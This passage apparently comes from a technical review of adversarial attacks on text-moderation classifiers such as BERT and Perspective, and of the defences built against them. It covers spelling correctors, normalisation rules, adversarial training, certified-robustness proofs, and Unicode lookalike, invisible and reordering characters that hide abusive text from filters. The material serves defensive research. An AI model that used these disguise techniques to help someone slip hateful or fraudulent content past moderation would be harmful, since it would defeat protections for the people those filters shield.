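| Average of the two | – | 73% | 80% |

The denoising model did no better than BERT against the whole attack, which disguised words and added text. When the attack only disguised words, the denoising model caught 64 per cent and BERT caught 61 per cent. BERT did better with the added text, which is why averaging the two models' scores helped.

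Jezabek and Singh also object to correctors that produce a single reading. They replace BERT's tokenizer and first layer of vectors with a network that reads characters, and leave the rest of the classifier unchanged. They train the network on misspelt sentences to produce the vectors that BERT would have used for the correct spelling. On film-review sentences, this raised accuracy under their attack from 42.2 to 57.0 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent. On Yelp reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 71.2 to 88.6 per cent and accuracy on unaltered text didn't change. The Yelp result is one of the better ones in this line of work, especially since the attack could be adapted to the new network.

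### Fixed rules at Facebook

Bhalerao's team worked with Facebook posts that beg for likes and shares. They listed ten kinds of disguise found in earlier papers and public posts, and wrote simple rules for five of them. One rule deletes a character repeated between letters, as in "l.i.k.e". Another maps lookalike characters to ordinary letters. For the other five, they built word vectors from edit distances, so that a misspelt word would have nearly the same vector as the original.

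Most of the improvement came from the rules. A classifier built on Facebook's fastText vectors ranked a begging post above an ordinary one 79 per cent of the time on unaltered posts and 64 per cent on disguised ones. Applying the rules raised the figure for disguised posts to 75 per cent. Disguise affected the new word vectors less, but they ranked unaltered posts less accurately. With the rules, they scored 70 per cent on unaltered posts and 67 per cent on disguised ones, so fastText was still the better choice.

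Researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the University of Waterloo later built a normaliser entirely from such rules. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, describe three kinds:

- For characters inserted into a word, the program counts the punctuation marks inside it. If there are enough of them and the word doesn't resemble a web address, it removes them and joins up the stray letters.
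- For lookalike characters, it uses a table of replacements.
- For censored words such as "i***t", it has a list of common toxic terms and restores any whose first and last letters and length match.

The program processed about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor. Bitton and colleagues left out anything that required knowledge of words because it would have taken too much computing. They tested the program with hate speech classifiers that other researchers had retrained on texts written to fool them. The table gives the scores of the classifier with the most such training.

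| Disguise | Score on disguised text | Score after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Invisible characters | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| Lookalike characters from other alphabets | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Punctuation inside words | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Added spaces | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Symbols and digits, as in leetspeak | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Typos | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The rules work almost perfectly on characters that don't belong in English words. They help only a little with punctuation, which has ordinary uses. A single dot, as in the "st.upid" that fooled Perspective in 2017, may well fall below the program's threshold. The program can't handle typos such as "idoit", because they contain only ordinary letters.

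### Training on attacked text

An operator can train the classifier on damaged text instead of repairing the text. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes two versions of this approach. The black-box version adds altered texts to the training data. The white-box version changes the training objective by shifting the model's input vectors in the direction that increases the loss most and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Zhou and colleagues used the white-box version in 2020 for a model that finds names in text.

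Pruthi and colleagues tried adding misspelt reviews to BERT's training data, but it barely helped. When they trained it on as many randomly misspelt reviews as clean ones, its accuracy after one edit chosen to fool it was 41.0 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent without the extra training. Repeatedly adding misspellings that fooled the current version of the model gave 47.0 per cent. The models had learned the altered examples well but did not cope with attacks on words they hadn't seen altered.

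Kurita's results look much better, with BERT catching 77 per cent of attacked toxic comments, up from 60. But the training and test texts were altered by the same attack, using the same word list. Kurita calls this a major limitation, because an attacker can easily change the list. Some of the gain also came from BERT flagging more comments of every kind. The published figures imply that the share of its flagged comments that were really toxic fell from about 59 to 51 per cent.

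Training on Charmer's edits later helped BERT far more, but it isn't clear how much of the difference from Pruthi's result comes from the stronger attack and how much from the training method. The choice of attack used in training does matter. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that an existing defence trained on word substitutions raised the success rate of character attacks by 3.3 percentage points.

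### When the attack can adapt

| Defence | Disguises in the test | Could the attack adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano's filter | Random changes to listed terms | No |
| Gong's context corrector | Random edits to the most telling words | No |
| Kurita's denoising model | Random changes to words on a list | No |
| Bhalerao's rules and vectors | One random disguise for each longer word | No |
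| Pruthi's corrector | Search over one or two edits | Yes |
| Jezabek and Singh's network | Search over up to ten words | Yes |
| Meta's rules | Random changes, plus 98 texts from security specialists | Only in the specialists' texts |

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) retested Pruthi's corrector against a stronger attacker, who could make one edit in every word but still couldn't change its first or last letter. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. The attack tried only a tiny fraction of the versions of each text, keeping the five most promising at each step.

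With an edit allowed in every word, the accuracy of BERT with the corrector fell from 89.6 to 53.2 per cent on film-review sentences. Its average across six language tasks fell from 78.2 to 35.3 per cent, compared with a fall from 86.2 to 6.6 for BERT alone and from 83.1 to 12.2 for BERT trained on random typos. The corrector still helped a lot, but its earlier success had depended on limiting the attacker to one or two edits. Editing every word of a long review takes many edits, but a four-word insult takes only four, two more than Pruthi's team allowed. Jones and colleagues proposed giving similar spellings a shared code instead, so that they could calculate the worst case exactly.

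Charmer later got past a corrector almost every time once it could change first letters, which a semi-character network depends on.

Meta's test used members of a cybersecurity team instead of a search. They wrote and altered hateful texts, at first from what they had seen online and then with the normaliser's code in front of them. The classifiers' average score on these 98 texts was 39.5 without the normaliser and 41.3 with it. Bitton and colleagues describe the normaliser's gains against such adaptive attackers as sufficient, but 1.8 points is a small gain. Many of the texts contained typos or leetspeak-style substitutions, which the normaliser's rules didn't cover. The team also repeated letters and replaced words with emoji. They probably didn't need the code, since the gaps in the rules are easy to find by experiment.

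### Damage to names, slang and dialect

A corrector changes any word it doesn't recognise, including many that are spelt correctly. Pruthi's team found this when they moved from film reviews to a task about whether two news sentences have the same meaning. Accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89 to 84 per cent because the corrector was replacing correctly spelt names with the neutral word. In the six tasks that Jones and colleagues used, the corrector lowered BERT's accuracy by an average of 8 points even without an attack. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the drop was 16 points.

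Gong and colleagues provide the best evidence about slang, because they also tested their corrector on misspellings that people had written. They corrected 571 tweets before a classifier labelled them racist, sexist or neither. Correction raised the F1 score for racist tweets from 0.623 to 0.660 but lowered it for sexist ones from 0.701 to 0.692. The corrector's 84 per cent restoration rate on synthetic errors might suggest far larger gains.

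Abbreviations caused some of the errors. The corrector changed "nsw" to "new". It also changed "kys", an abusive abbreviation of "kill yourself", to "keys", and the classifier then got the tweet wrong. Gong and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adding every word that appeared more than five times in the training tweets to the dictionary. That protects established slang such as "lol", but not the newest or rarest terms, which moderators are also least likely to know.

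The same thing would presumably happen to dialect. A Scot who writes "wisnae" for "wasn't" has not made a typo, but a corrector with a standard English dictionary cannot tell the difference. None of these teams measured the effect on dialect or counted how often a corrector turns an innocent word into an insult. Such errors would be a new form of the Scunthorpe problem, since an unusual surname might be one edit away from a swear word. Fixed rules for odd characters carry less of this risk. Meta's normaliser changed the scores on unaltered hate speech texts by at most a quarter of a point.

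### What recent work has kept

Training on attacked text has lasted best. Jigsaw used it for Perspective's byte model, and the 2025 work on CLIP used it for the text encoder. It makes the model itself resistant, so no separate corrector can miscorrect a name before the text reaches the model.

By 2024 researchers mainly used the semi-character corrector as a target for attacks, as in Abad Rocamora's experiments. Large language models have largely taken over the task of guessing a word from its context, and they can either correct a disguised comment or classify it directly. They were trained on far more names and slang than Pruthi's network, whose vocabulary was 10,000 words from film reviews.

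## Guaranteed resistance to a limited number of edits, 2019 to 2025

A defence that survives one attack may still fail against a stronger one, as Pruthi's spelling corrector did. A guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no edit the threat model permits will change the label the classifier gives a particular text. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Robust accuracy is at least this figure and at most the accuracy under an attack.

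Testing every permitted edit would also amount to a proof, but there are far too many. With lowercase letters alone, "idiot" has 285 variants one edit away:

- 5 deletions
- 125 replacements, from 25 other letters in each of 5 positions
- 151 insertions, from 26 letters in each of 6 gaps, minus 5 duplicates (doubling a letter gives the same result on either side of it)
- 4 swaps of neighbouring letters

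Ten such words, each edited once, give 285¹⁰ or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ texts. A computer classifying a billion texts per second would need more than 100 million years to classify them all.

### Interval bounds

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, began with a much smaller set of typos. Their attacker could only replace a character with one particular neighbour on an American keyboard. Even so, one film-review sentence had 1,436,026 versions with up to three typos.

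Their method calculates a range for every number inside the network. It runs each single typo through the first layer and records the lowest and highest value of each unit. To cover three typos, it triples the effect of each single typo on the input. The combined effect of any three typos is the average of their tripled effects, so it must lie within the resulting range. Later layers need only the ranges:

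lowest output = Σ (positive weight × lowest input) + Σ (negative weight × highest input) + bias

The rule for the highest output is the same, but with "lowest input" and "highest input" swapped. Suppose that typos can move unit A between 1 and 2 and unit B between 0 and 1, and that the score for "toxic" exceeds the score for "not toxic" by 2A − B. This lead is smallest when A and B are both 1, which gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. Since the lead is always positive, no permitted typo can change the label.

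The calculation assumes that A can be at its lowest while B is at its highest, even if no single text produces both. This excess caution builds up from layer to layer, and in an ordinary network the ranges usually become too wide to prove much. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow:

training loss = κ × loss on the original text + (1 − κ) × loss in the worst case that the ranges allow

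They lowered κ from 1 to 0.25 during training. The table shows accuracy on film-review sentences with up to three typos. The last column is based on tests of every permitted version of every sentence.

| Training | No typos | HotFlip attack | Every permitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With HotFlip's typos | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
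| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The network trained on HotFlip's typos seemed resistant only because HotFlip was also used to test it. In one case the attack missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the label from negative to positive. The gap between accuracy under attack and accuracy under the full check was much smaller on news topics with up to two typos, where the network scored 85.5 per cent under attack and 81.6 under the full check. Interval training scored 87.1 per cent on that check and 87.6 on clean news, about two points below ordinary training.

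The networks were shallow, and the ranges get looser as layers are added. The method also leaves out insertions and deletions, which shift every later character to a new position.

### One code for similar spellings

Jones and colleagues' method gives a word and its likely typos the same code, and the classifier receives only the codes. Unlike a spelling corrector, the method doesn't have to work out which word the writer meant. If all the permitted typos of a word share its code, none of them can affect the result.

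Choosing codes for words is difficult because one typo may come from several words. Jones and colleagues give the example of "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt", allowing one edit per word and keeping the first and last letters fixed. "Aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", and "abot" from "abet" or "about". If all five words shared a code, no typo would change it, but the classifier couldn't tell "about" from "aunt". Separate codes would let it tell them apart, but an attacker could change the code for "aunt" by typing "aut". Jones and colleagues call resistance to typos "stability" and the preservation of differences between words "fidelity".

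One compromise is to give "at", "aunt" and "abet" one code, and "about" and "abrupt" another. An ambiguous typo gets the code of the most common word it could have come from, so "abot" gets the code for "about". "Abet" is the only one of the five words whose typos can get the wrong code, and it is rare.

The method scores a set of groups like this:

stability = −Σ frequency of word × number of codes its typos can receive

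fidelity = −Σ frequency of word × ‖word's vector − group's average vector‖²

Each word's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, and common words count for more in the average. For a group of two words with frequencies p and q, the loss of fidelity is 2pq / (p + q). Merging two words that each make up 1 per cent of text reduces fidelity by 0.01. If one makes up only 0.01 per cent, the loss is about 0.0002, so the method tends to merge rare words into common ones. It starts with 100,000 words in separate groups and repeatedly merges the pair that most improves 0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × stability.

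BERT then receives the sentence with each word replaced by the most common word in its group. For 66 per cent of film-review sentences, every permitted combination of typos produced the same coded sentence. Most of the others had only a few coded versions, so Jones and colleagues could test them all and calculate robust accuracy exactly.

On film reviews, BERT with the codes was 83.1 per cent accurate on clean text and 80.7 per cent in the worst case. Across six language tasks, it averaged 76.1 per cent on clean text and 71.3 per cent in the worst case. Plain BERT averaged 86.2 per cent on clean text, so the guarantee lowered accuracy there by about 10 points. The same codes worked for all six tasks, so an operator could build them once and reuse them.

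Merging words might harm moderation more. "Moron" is one deletion away from "moon", so giving them the same code would improve stability. But BERT would then receive "moon" for both words and miss the insult.

### Deleting most of the text at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) presents a guarantee that works with any classifier and covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. The method makes many copies of a text, deletes each character from each copy with probability p, classifies the shortened copies and takes a majority vote.

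To see why this limits an attacker, suppose that someone replaces r characters. Now delete the same positions from the original and the altered text. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r replaced characters, and the two shortened texts are identical. The winning label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If there are two categories and the label starts with a share μ, it keeps its majority as long as μ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. Rounding down gives the number of edits covered:

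r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the guarantee covers five edits. A unanimous vote would raise that only to six. The proof for insertions and deletions is harder but gives the same limit.

Deleting so much works best for long inputs with evidence spread throughout, and the main tests were on malware. The classifier read the bytes of Windows programs and labelled each program harmful or harmless. With 99.5 per cent of the bytes deleted, accuracy on one collection fell from 98.9 to 96.5 per cent. For 91 per cent of the files, the label was correct and no change of up to 128 bytes could alter it. The median guarantee covered changes of up to 137 bytes, about 0.06 per cent of the file.

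The program can also require fewer votes for "harmful" than for "harmless", since malware writers gain little from making harmless files look dangerous. This raised the median guarantee for harmful files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. A moderator could use the same adjustment for abusive comments.

Short comments are a much worse fit. By the formula, covering even one edit requires a p of at least 0.5. At 0.5, on average, half of the 16 characters in "you are an idiot" would be deleted, and "idiot" would remain intact in only one copy out of 32.

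*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to text, but deleted whole words and counted edits in words. A misspelt word therefore counts as one edit however many of its letters change. The table shows results for RoBERTa with 80 to 95 per cent of the words deleted.

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
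| News topics | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 words | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

The spam result is impressive because the guarantee barely reduced accuracy. A spammer who disguised six sales words in a typical message would not get it past the filter. Adding harmless words is still a threat because a spammer can easily add more than six, as in Lowd and Meek's experiments.

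A fixed deletion rate wastes some of the evidence in long texts. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts. In the most carefully tuned version, the average guarantee for spam rose from 5.0 to 12.4 words, while accuracy fell from 97.8 to 96.9 per cent. For film reviews, the average guarantee rose only from 2.4 to 2.8 words.

All the text experiments used 1,000 shortened copies of each text to choose a label and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee, which is only statistical, with a confidence level of 95 per cent. An operator could avoid most of this computing by taking the vote without calculating how many edits it withstands. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy" certificates that need less computing, including one for insertions into text, but their guarantee holds only on average across inputs.

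### Limiting the effect of each edit

Random voting would be unnecessary if one could calculate how far a single edit can move a classifier's scores. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, do this for convolutional networks, which read a text through a sliding window of characters. The margin is the predicted category's lead over the runner-up. If one edit can change it by at most G, then

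number of edits covered = ⌊margin / G⌋

G is called a Lipschitz constant. With a margin of 2.4 and a G of 1, the label is safe against any two edits.

Insertions are manageable here because the network adds up the results from all its windows. A new letter pushes the rest of the text along, but a window that doesn't contain the new letter still has the same contents and contributes the same amount. Only a few windows around the edit change. To limit their effect, the method multiplies three quantities:

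G = difference between the two categories' output weights × greatest amplification in the convolutional layers × greatest change to the character vectors from one edit

The last quantity is the length of the longest character vector for an insertion or deletion, and the greatest distance between two character vectors for a replacement. During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps G at or below 1.

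Computing the guarantee then takes a single run of the network. For a news item this took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds to test every single edit. The table shows, for each collection, the version with the highest guaranteed accuracy at one edit. The fake-news figures come from only 50 articles.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | One edit: all tested | One edit: guaranteed | Two edits: under Charmer | Two edits: guaranteed |
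|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Full film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

These networks are too inaccurate to use for tasks other than detecting fake news. In a separate comparison, similar networks without the limit on G classified 86 to 89 per cent of film-review sentences correctly, but the method could not guarantee resistance to edits for any sentence. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 56 per cent.

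The results also weaken the case for certifying against one edit. The Charmer attack came within 0.2 percentage points of the exhaustive check in every version tested, so a good attack now measures robust accuracy at one edit almost exactly. HotFlip missed far more in 2019, but that test allowed three typos. A guarantee would be more useful at two edits, where exhaustive testing became too slow, but the true robust accuracy on news topics could still be between 13.9 and 46.5 per cent.

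Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried random deletion on the same networks. At one edit, it guaranteed the result for slightly more film-review sentences (21.1 per cent, compared with 18.7) but far fewer news items (4.6 per cent, compared with 38.8). They don't mention retraining the networks on shortened texts, which the *RS-Del* team recommends, so the comparison may be unfair to deletion.

Extending the Lipschitz method to models like BERT would be difficult because one edit can change how the tokenizer splits a word, and the standard transformer design has no finite Lipschitz constant. *CluCERT* (2025) offers guarantees for large language models, but it counts replaced tokens and assumes that the number of tokens stays the same. The guarantees don't apply if, for example, "idiot" is one token and "idoit" is three.

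### Disguises outside the limits

The protection a guarantee gives depends on how it counts edits. The shared-code method allows one edit inside each word, using lowercase letters. The Lipschitz method counts edited characters, and *CERT-ED* counts edited words, where words are separated by spaces.

| "Idiot" becomes | Does the shared-code method cover it? | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
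| idoit | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| id iot | No | 1 | 2 |
| 1d10t | No | 3 | 1 |
| i d i o t | No | 4 | 5 |
| walnut | No | 5 | 1 |

Inserting a space adds only one character, but it splits one word into two. Putting spaces between all the letters exceeds the typical guarantee for news items and film reviews, whether edits are counted in characters or words. Replacing a word counts as only one word edit, so *CERT-ED* can cover it in a long email.

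Comments are often short, and short texts are harder to protect. The news items for which the Lipschitz method could guarantee resistance to one edit averaged 259 characters, and the rest averaged 228. For film-review sentences, the averages were 127 and 98. The papers that introduced the four methods did not test them on abusive comments.

A stronger guarantee wouldn't necessarily help, because edit distance doesn't measure meaning. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A classifier whose label for the first sentence is guaranteed against one replaced word must give the other two the same label, and one of them will be wrong. A guarantee that covered "walnut" as a disguise for "idiot" would have to allow five character edits, which is enough to turn "idiot" into any other five-letter word. A classifier with that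 guarantee for "you are an idiot" would also have to label "you are an actor" toxic.

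## Lookalike and invisible characters, 2019 to 2026

Someone can also alter a comment without visibly changing it. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number, and a font supplies its shape on the screen. The Latin letter "a" (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter "а" (U+0430), used in Russian, have different numbers but look identical in most fonts.

If a commenter writes "brat" with a Cyrillic "а" instead of the Latin "a", the edit distance from the ordinary spelling is only 1. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, the Latin letter takes one byte and the Cyrillic letter two, so the word grows from four bytes to five. A whole-word tokenizer returns the unknown token. BERT's tokenizer splits the word around the Cyrillic letter if its vocabulary includes that letter, and otherwise marks the whole word as unknown. A byte model receives the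 codes for "b" and "r", then two bytes that are common mainly in Cyrillic text, then the code for "t".

A typo would affect the classifier in much the same way as a lookalike character, but readers and moderators could see the typo. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues give an example from Google Translate in *Bad Characters* (2021). It correctly translated "paypal" from English to Russian as "PayPal", but when one "a" was Cyrillic, it returned "папа", the Russian for "father".

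### Characters with a similar shape

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, studied changes that readers can see but easily read past. Their program, VIPER, goes through a text and replaces each character with a fixed probability, choosing from up to 20 visual neighbours. They found these neighbours in three ways:

- They drew each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and compared the 576 brightness values. The closest match can be a different letter or a digit, such as "1" for "i".
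- They searched Unicode's official character names for variants of the same letter, such as "Latin small letter a with grave" for "a". Some of these look quite different, such as the Cyrillic "и" for "i".
- They picked one accented version of each letter by hand, which turns "professor" into something like "přôfêssoř".

Six people with native or near-native English then tried to type out the original sentences. They copied 75 per cent of the accented sentences without a mistake, compared with 72.5 per cent of the unaltered ones, so the accents seem to have made almost no difference. The other two kinds of neighbour were harder to read, but even with 80 per cent of the characters replaced, people recovered at least 93 per cent of the characters on average.

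Programs did much worse than people. With 40 per cent of the characters replaced by variants with similar names, three programs that label parts of speech fell below 60 per cent of their original scores. The hand-picked accents lowered the scores just as much, although people found them far easier to read.

Comparing scores overstates how well the toxicity classifier held up. It seemed the most robust because it lost 30 per cent of its score only when VIPER replaced 90 per cent of the characters. But the score measures how well it ranks comments, and guessing gets 0.5 out of 1, so even a useless classifier would have lost only about half. At a more realistic setting, with a tenth of the characters replaced, the toxicity scores of 24.1 per cent of toxic comments fell. VIPER picks characters at random, but in 55 per cent of these cases it had altered one of 20 offensive words that Eger's team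 listed. Someone who altered only the insult would presumably succeed more often with fewer changes.

Eger and colleagues tried three defences. They trained the models on text with 20 per cent of its characters replaced. They also gave the models the pixel values of each character, so that "a" and "à" started with similar vectors. The third defence was a rule that replaced every unusual character with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark closest in shape.

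With half the characters replaced, the training raised the score for labelling parts of speech by about 12 percentage points. The pixel values alone lowered it slightly, but the two together raised it by about 20 points. The simple rule restored scores on accented text almost to their original level. It did worse on the more varied replacements, where the combination of training and pixel values beat it on every task except toxicity. The rule also slightly lowered scores on unaltered text, because even English texts contain some foreign characters.

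### Changes that readers can't see

Boucher's team looked for changes that leave no trace on the screen, or one too slight to notice. They describe four kinds.

| Kind of change | Why the text looks the same | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The added codes have no shape and no width | Extra unknown tokens, or one word split into several |
| Homoglyphs | The replacement has the same shape, or nearly so | A rare or unknown token |
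| Reordering | Control codes make the screen show the letters in a different order from the stored one | The letters in their stored order |
| Deletions | A backspace code hides the letter before it | The hidden letter as well |

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so software has a legitimate use for the control codes when it displays, for example, an English phrase in an Arabic newspaper. But in one of Boucher's examples, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234" while the stored digits are 4321, and the program translates the stored number.

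The black-box search for the most damaging changes started with 32 random sets of changes, combined them for up to ten rounds and kept the best. Each text could have up to five changes. An invisible character or homoglyph change involved one character, a deletion involved two and a reordering involved ten.

Boucher and colleagues tested homoglyphs, reordering and deletions on 250 toxic Wikipedia comments. Each made IBM's open toxicity classifier much less accurate, by up to 75 per cent. The sentence "You are a coward and a fool" scored 96.8 per cent toxic, but only 8.2 per cent with five hidden letters. Perspective, which they tested on 50 comments, was also vulnerable. Across all the language tasks in the study, they found that one change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models and that three could break most of them.

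Invisible characters had no effect on the toxicity classifiers, or on two other models that find names and recognise emotions. Those two were versions of BERT, whose standard tokenizer has a line of code that deletes such characters before it looks up words in its vocabulary. This probably explains why the characters had no effect.

The search normally used the model's scores, but the team also tried it with only the final label on one task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The attacker aimed for each of the three answers in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attacks would have succeeded without any changes. With five changes, the attack succeeded up to 79.6 per cent of the time using only labels, compared with 80.0 per cent using scores. The label-only result is relevant to moderation because people there rarely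 see a score. But the search still makes about 350 attempts per text, far more than anyone would make by posting and checking.

On the same task, ten changes of this kind fooled the model about as often as TextBugger, DeepWordBug and similar attacks, which use visible typos. The advantage of invisible changes is that the text still looks normal, and an attacker can keep adding them. Deletions are the least practical because copying and pasting usually drops the hidden letters, so an attacker has to send the stored codes directly to the classifier, which an ordinary comment box may not allow.

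### Cleaning the text before classifying it

An operator can delete the invisible characters, since most of them carry no meaning. However, Persian uses one of them inside many ordinary words, and another joins simple emoji into more complex ones. The operator can limit the damage to such text by deleting the characters only from the copy that the classifier reads.

To undo reordering, a program has to apply Unicode's display rules and save the letters in the order in which they would appear. If it merely deletes the control codes, the letters stay scrambled. To undo deletions, it has to remove each backspace code together with the letter it hides. Boucher and colleagues doubt that many applications have any legitimate use for backspace codes, so an operator could also flag any text that contains them.

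Compatibility normalisation, which most programming languages offer as a standard function called NFKC, replaces some homoglyphs (lookalike characters) with ordinary ones. It works on characters that Unicode lists as variants of others, including bold mathematical letters, the wide letters used in East Asian text, circled digits and joined letters such as "ﬁ". It does little harm to text in most languages, though it turns "2³" into "23". It doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode doesn't list that letter as a variant of the Latin one.

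The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, publishes a table of lookalike characters. The table covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A program can compare two strings by replacing each character with its representative from the table. If the resulting strings, known as skeletons, match, people could confuse the originals. A website can use this check to stop a new user from registering "аdmin" with a Cyrillic "а".

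The table was made for comparing strings and can do damage if an operator uses it to clean up text. These examples apply each method on its own.

| Text | After compatibility normalisation | After the lookalike table |
|---|---|---|
| 𝐛𝐫𝐚𝐭, in bold mathematical letters | brat | brat |
| brаt, with a Cyrillic "а" | unchanged | brat |
| brát, with an accent | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1diot | unchanged | ldiot |
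| moron | unchanged | rnoron |
| ſilly, with an old-fashioned long "s" | silly | filly |
| сор, Russian for "litter" | unchanged | cop |

The skeleton of "moron" is "rnoron", because "rn" looks like "m" in many fonts. A list of banned words still works if the operator converts it in the same way, since a disguised "moron" and the listed one then have the same skeleton. But "rnoron" is not useful to a neural classifier trained on ordinary English. According to documentation on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, skeletons are not intended for display, storage or transmission. In another post, paultendo describes a program that leaves out the rule for "m" to avoid false alarms.

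The Russian example is more serious for a site with users in many countries. One remedy is to convert only words that mix alphabets. That protects "сор", but lets through an English word spelt entirely with Cyrillic letters. Removing accents has a similar drawback. It would turn "brát" into "brat", but also the Spanish "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"), which a Spanish word list might well block.

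Instead of applying all these rules, a program can draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition, which converts scanned pages to text. Boucher and colleagues tried this on the altered sentences from their attack on an English-to-French translation model. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs. It also lowered translation scores on unaltered sentences by 6.2 per cent, because the recognition software sometimes misread them.

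Those results came from software tuned to the same font that drew the images. The team didn't repeat the test on toxic comments, so the results provide little evidence about moderation. Recognition tuned for English would have trouble with other alphabets, and even perfect recognition would leave "1d10t" unchanged. Drawing and reading every comment also takes far more computing than looking up characters in a table. The lookup seems better for most sites, especially since Meta's rule-based normaliser had already undone most of the damage from invisible and lookalike characters in English.

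### Who uses them

Scammers were using these characters before researchers tested them on language models. Boucher and colleagues trace lookalikes back to July 2000, when somebody registered "paypaI.com", with a capital "I" in place of the last letter of "paypal", to collect passwords. In 2018 the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed invisible characters they had found in blackmail emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts that late in 2018 the security firm Avanan discovered phishing emails that used invisible characters inside web addresses to get past Microsoft's filters.

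The best evidence on hateful posts comes from *Hiding in Plain Sight* by Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023). They took 41 offensive English words and replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic lookalike, which gave them 247 search terms. In December 2022 they searched Twitter and found 90,788 different tweets by 31,878 accounts, the oldest from 2009.

The tweets contained far more lookalikes than the search required, with an average of 17 non-Latin characters each, not counting emoji. Many of these characters came from alphabets other than Cyrillic. This suggests that many writers disguised whole sentences, perhaps with a program, instead of changing one letter in an insult.

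Two people classified 40 per cent of a random sample of 700 tweets as hate speech, nearly all of it misogynistic, and 98 per cent as offensive. Cooper and colleagues then ran seven freely available hate speech detectors on three versions of the sample.

| Version of the tweets | F1 scores of the seven detectors |
|---|---|
| As posted | 0.04 to 0.52 |
| Cyrillic lookalikes replaced with Latin letters | 0.52 to 0.67 |
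| All lookalikes replaced with Latin letters | 0.59 to 0.71 |

The weakest detector found 2 per cent of the hateful tweets as posted and 48 per cent after all the replacements. The detectors' scores are poor even on the restored text. Because 40 per cent of the sample was hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would score 0.57. All seven detectors scored lower than that on the original tweets, and the best did only moderately better once the lookalikes were gone. With the disguise removed, the detectors still had the harder job of separating hate speech from other swearing.

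The lookalikes also caused errors in Twitter's language detection, which labelled 60.5 per cent of the sample as Czech and 21 per cent as English, although the human readers judged 92 per cent to be in English. If a site chooses a classifier by language, such an error could send a post to the wrong classifier.

Cooper and colleagues restored many of the characters by hand because none of the five software libraries they examined could restore them all. One turned the Cyrillic "п" into "p", which matches its sound, but in these tweets it stood for "n". Another deleted most of the Cyrillic letters. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, in *The Lies Characters Tell* (2025), later used language models to restore the text, either by asking the model which characters to replace or by blanking them out and asking it to fill the gaps. Neither method needs a fixed table of replacements, which becomes outdated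 as Unicode adds characters.

The collection shows that people post hateful text with lookalikes, but not how common this is. The search found only tweets containing an offensive word with a single letter replaced, so it would have missed tweets whose only disguised words had two letters replaced. The collection also doesn't show why people used lookalikes. A fifth of the sample was sexually explicit, so some of the tweets may have been advertising. Some writers may have liked how the letters looked.

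### Training on disguised text

Cooper's team also trained the seven detectors on part of the sample, without restoring the letters, and tested them on the rest. Five then scored above 0.85, much better than the untrained detectors on restored text. Some of this gain probably came from learning what the two readers counted as hate speech. To measure how much came from handling the lookalikes, the team would also have needed to train the detectors on the restored tweets.

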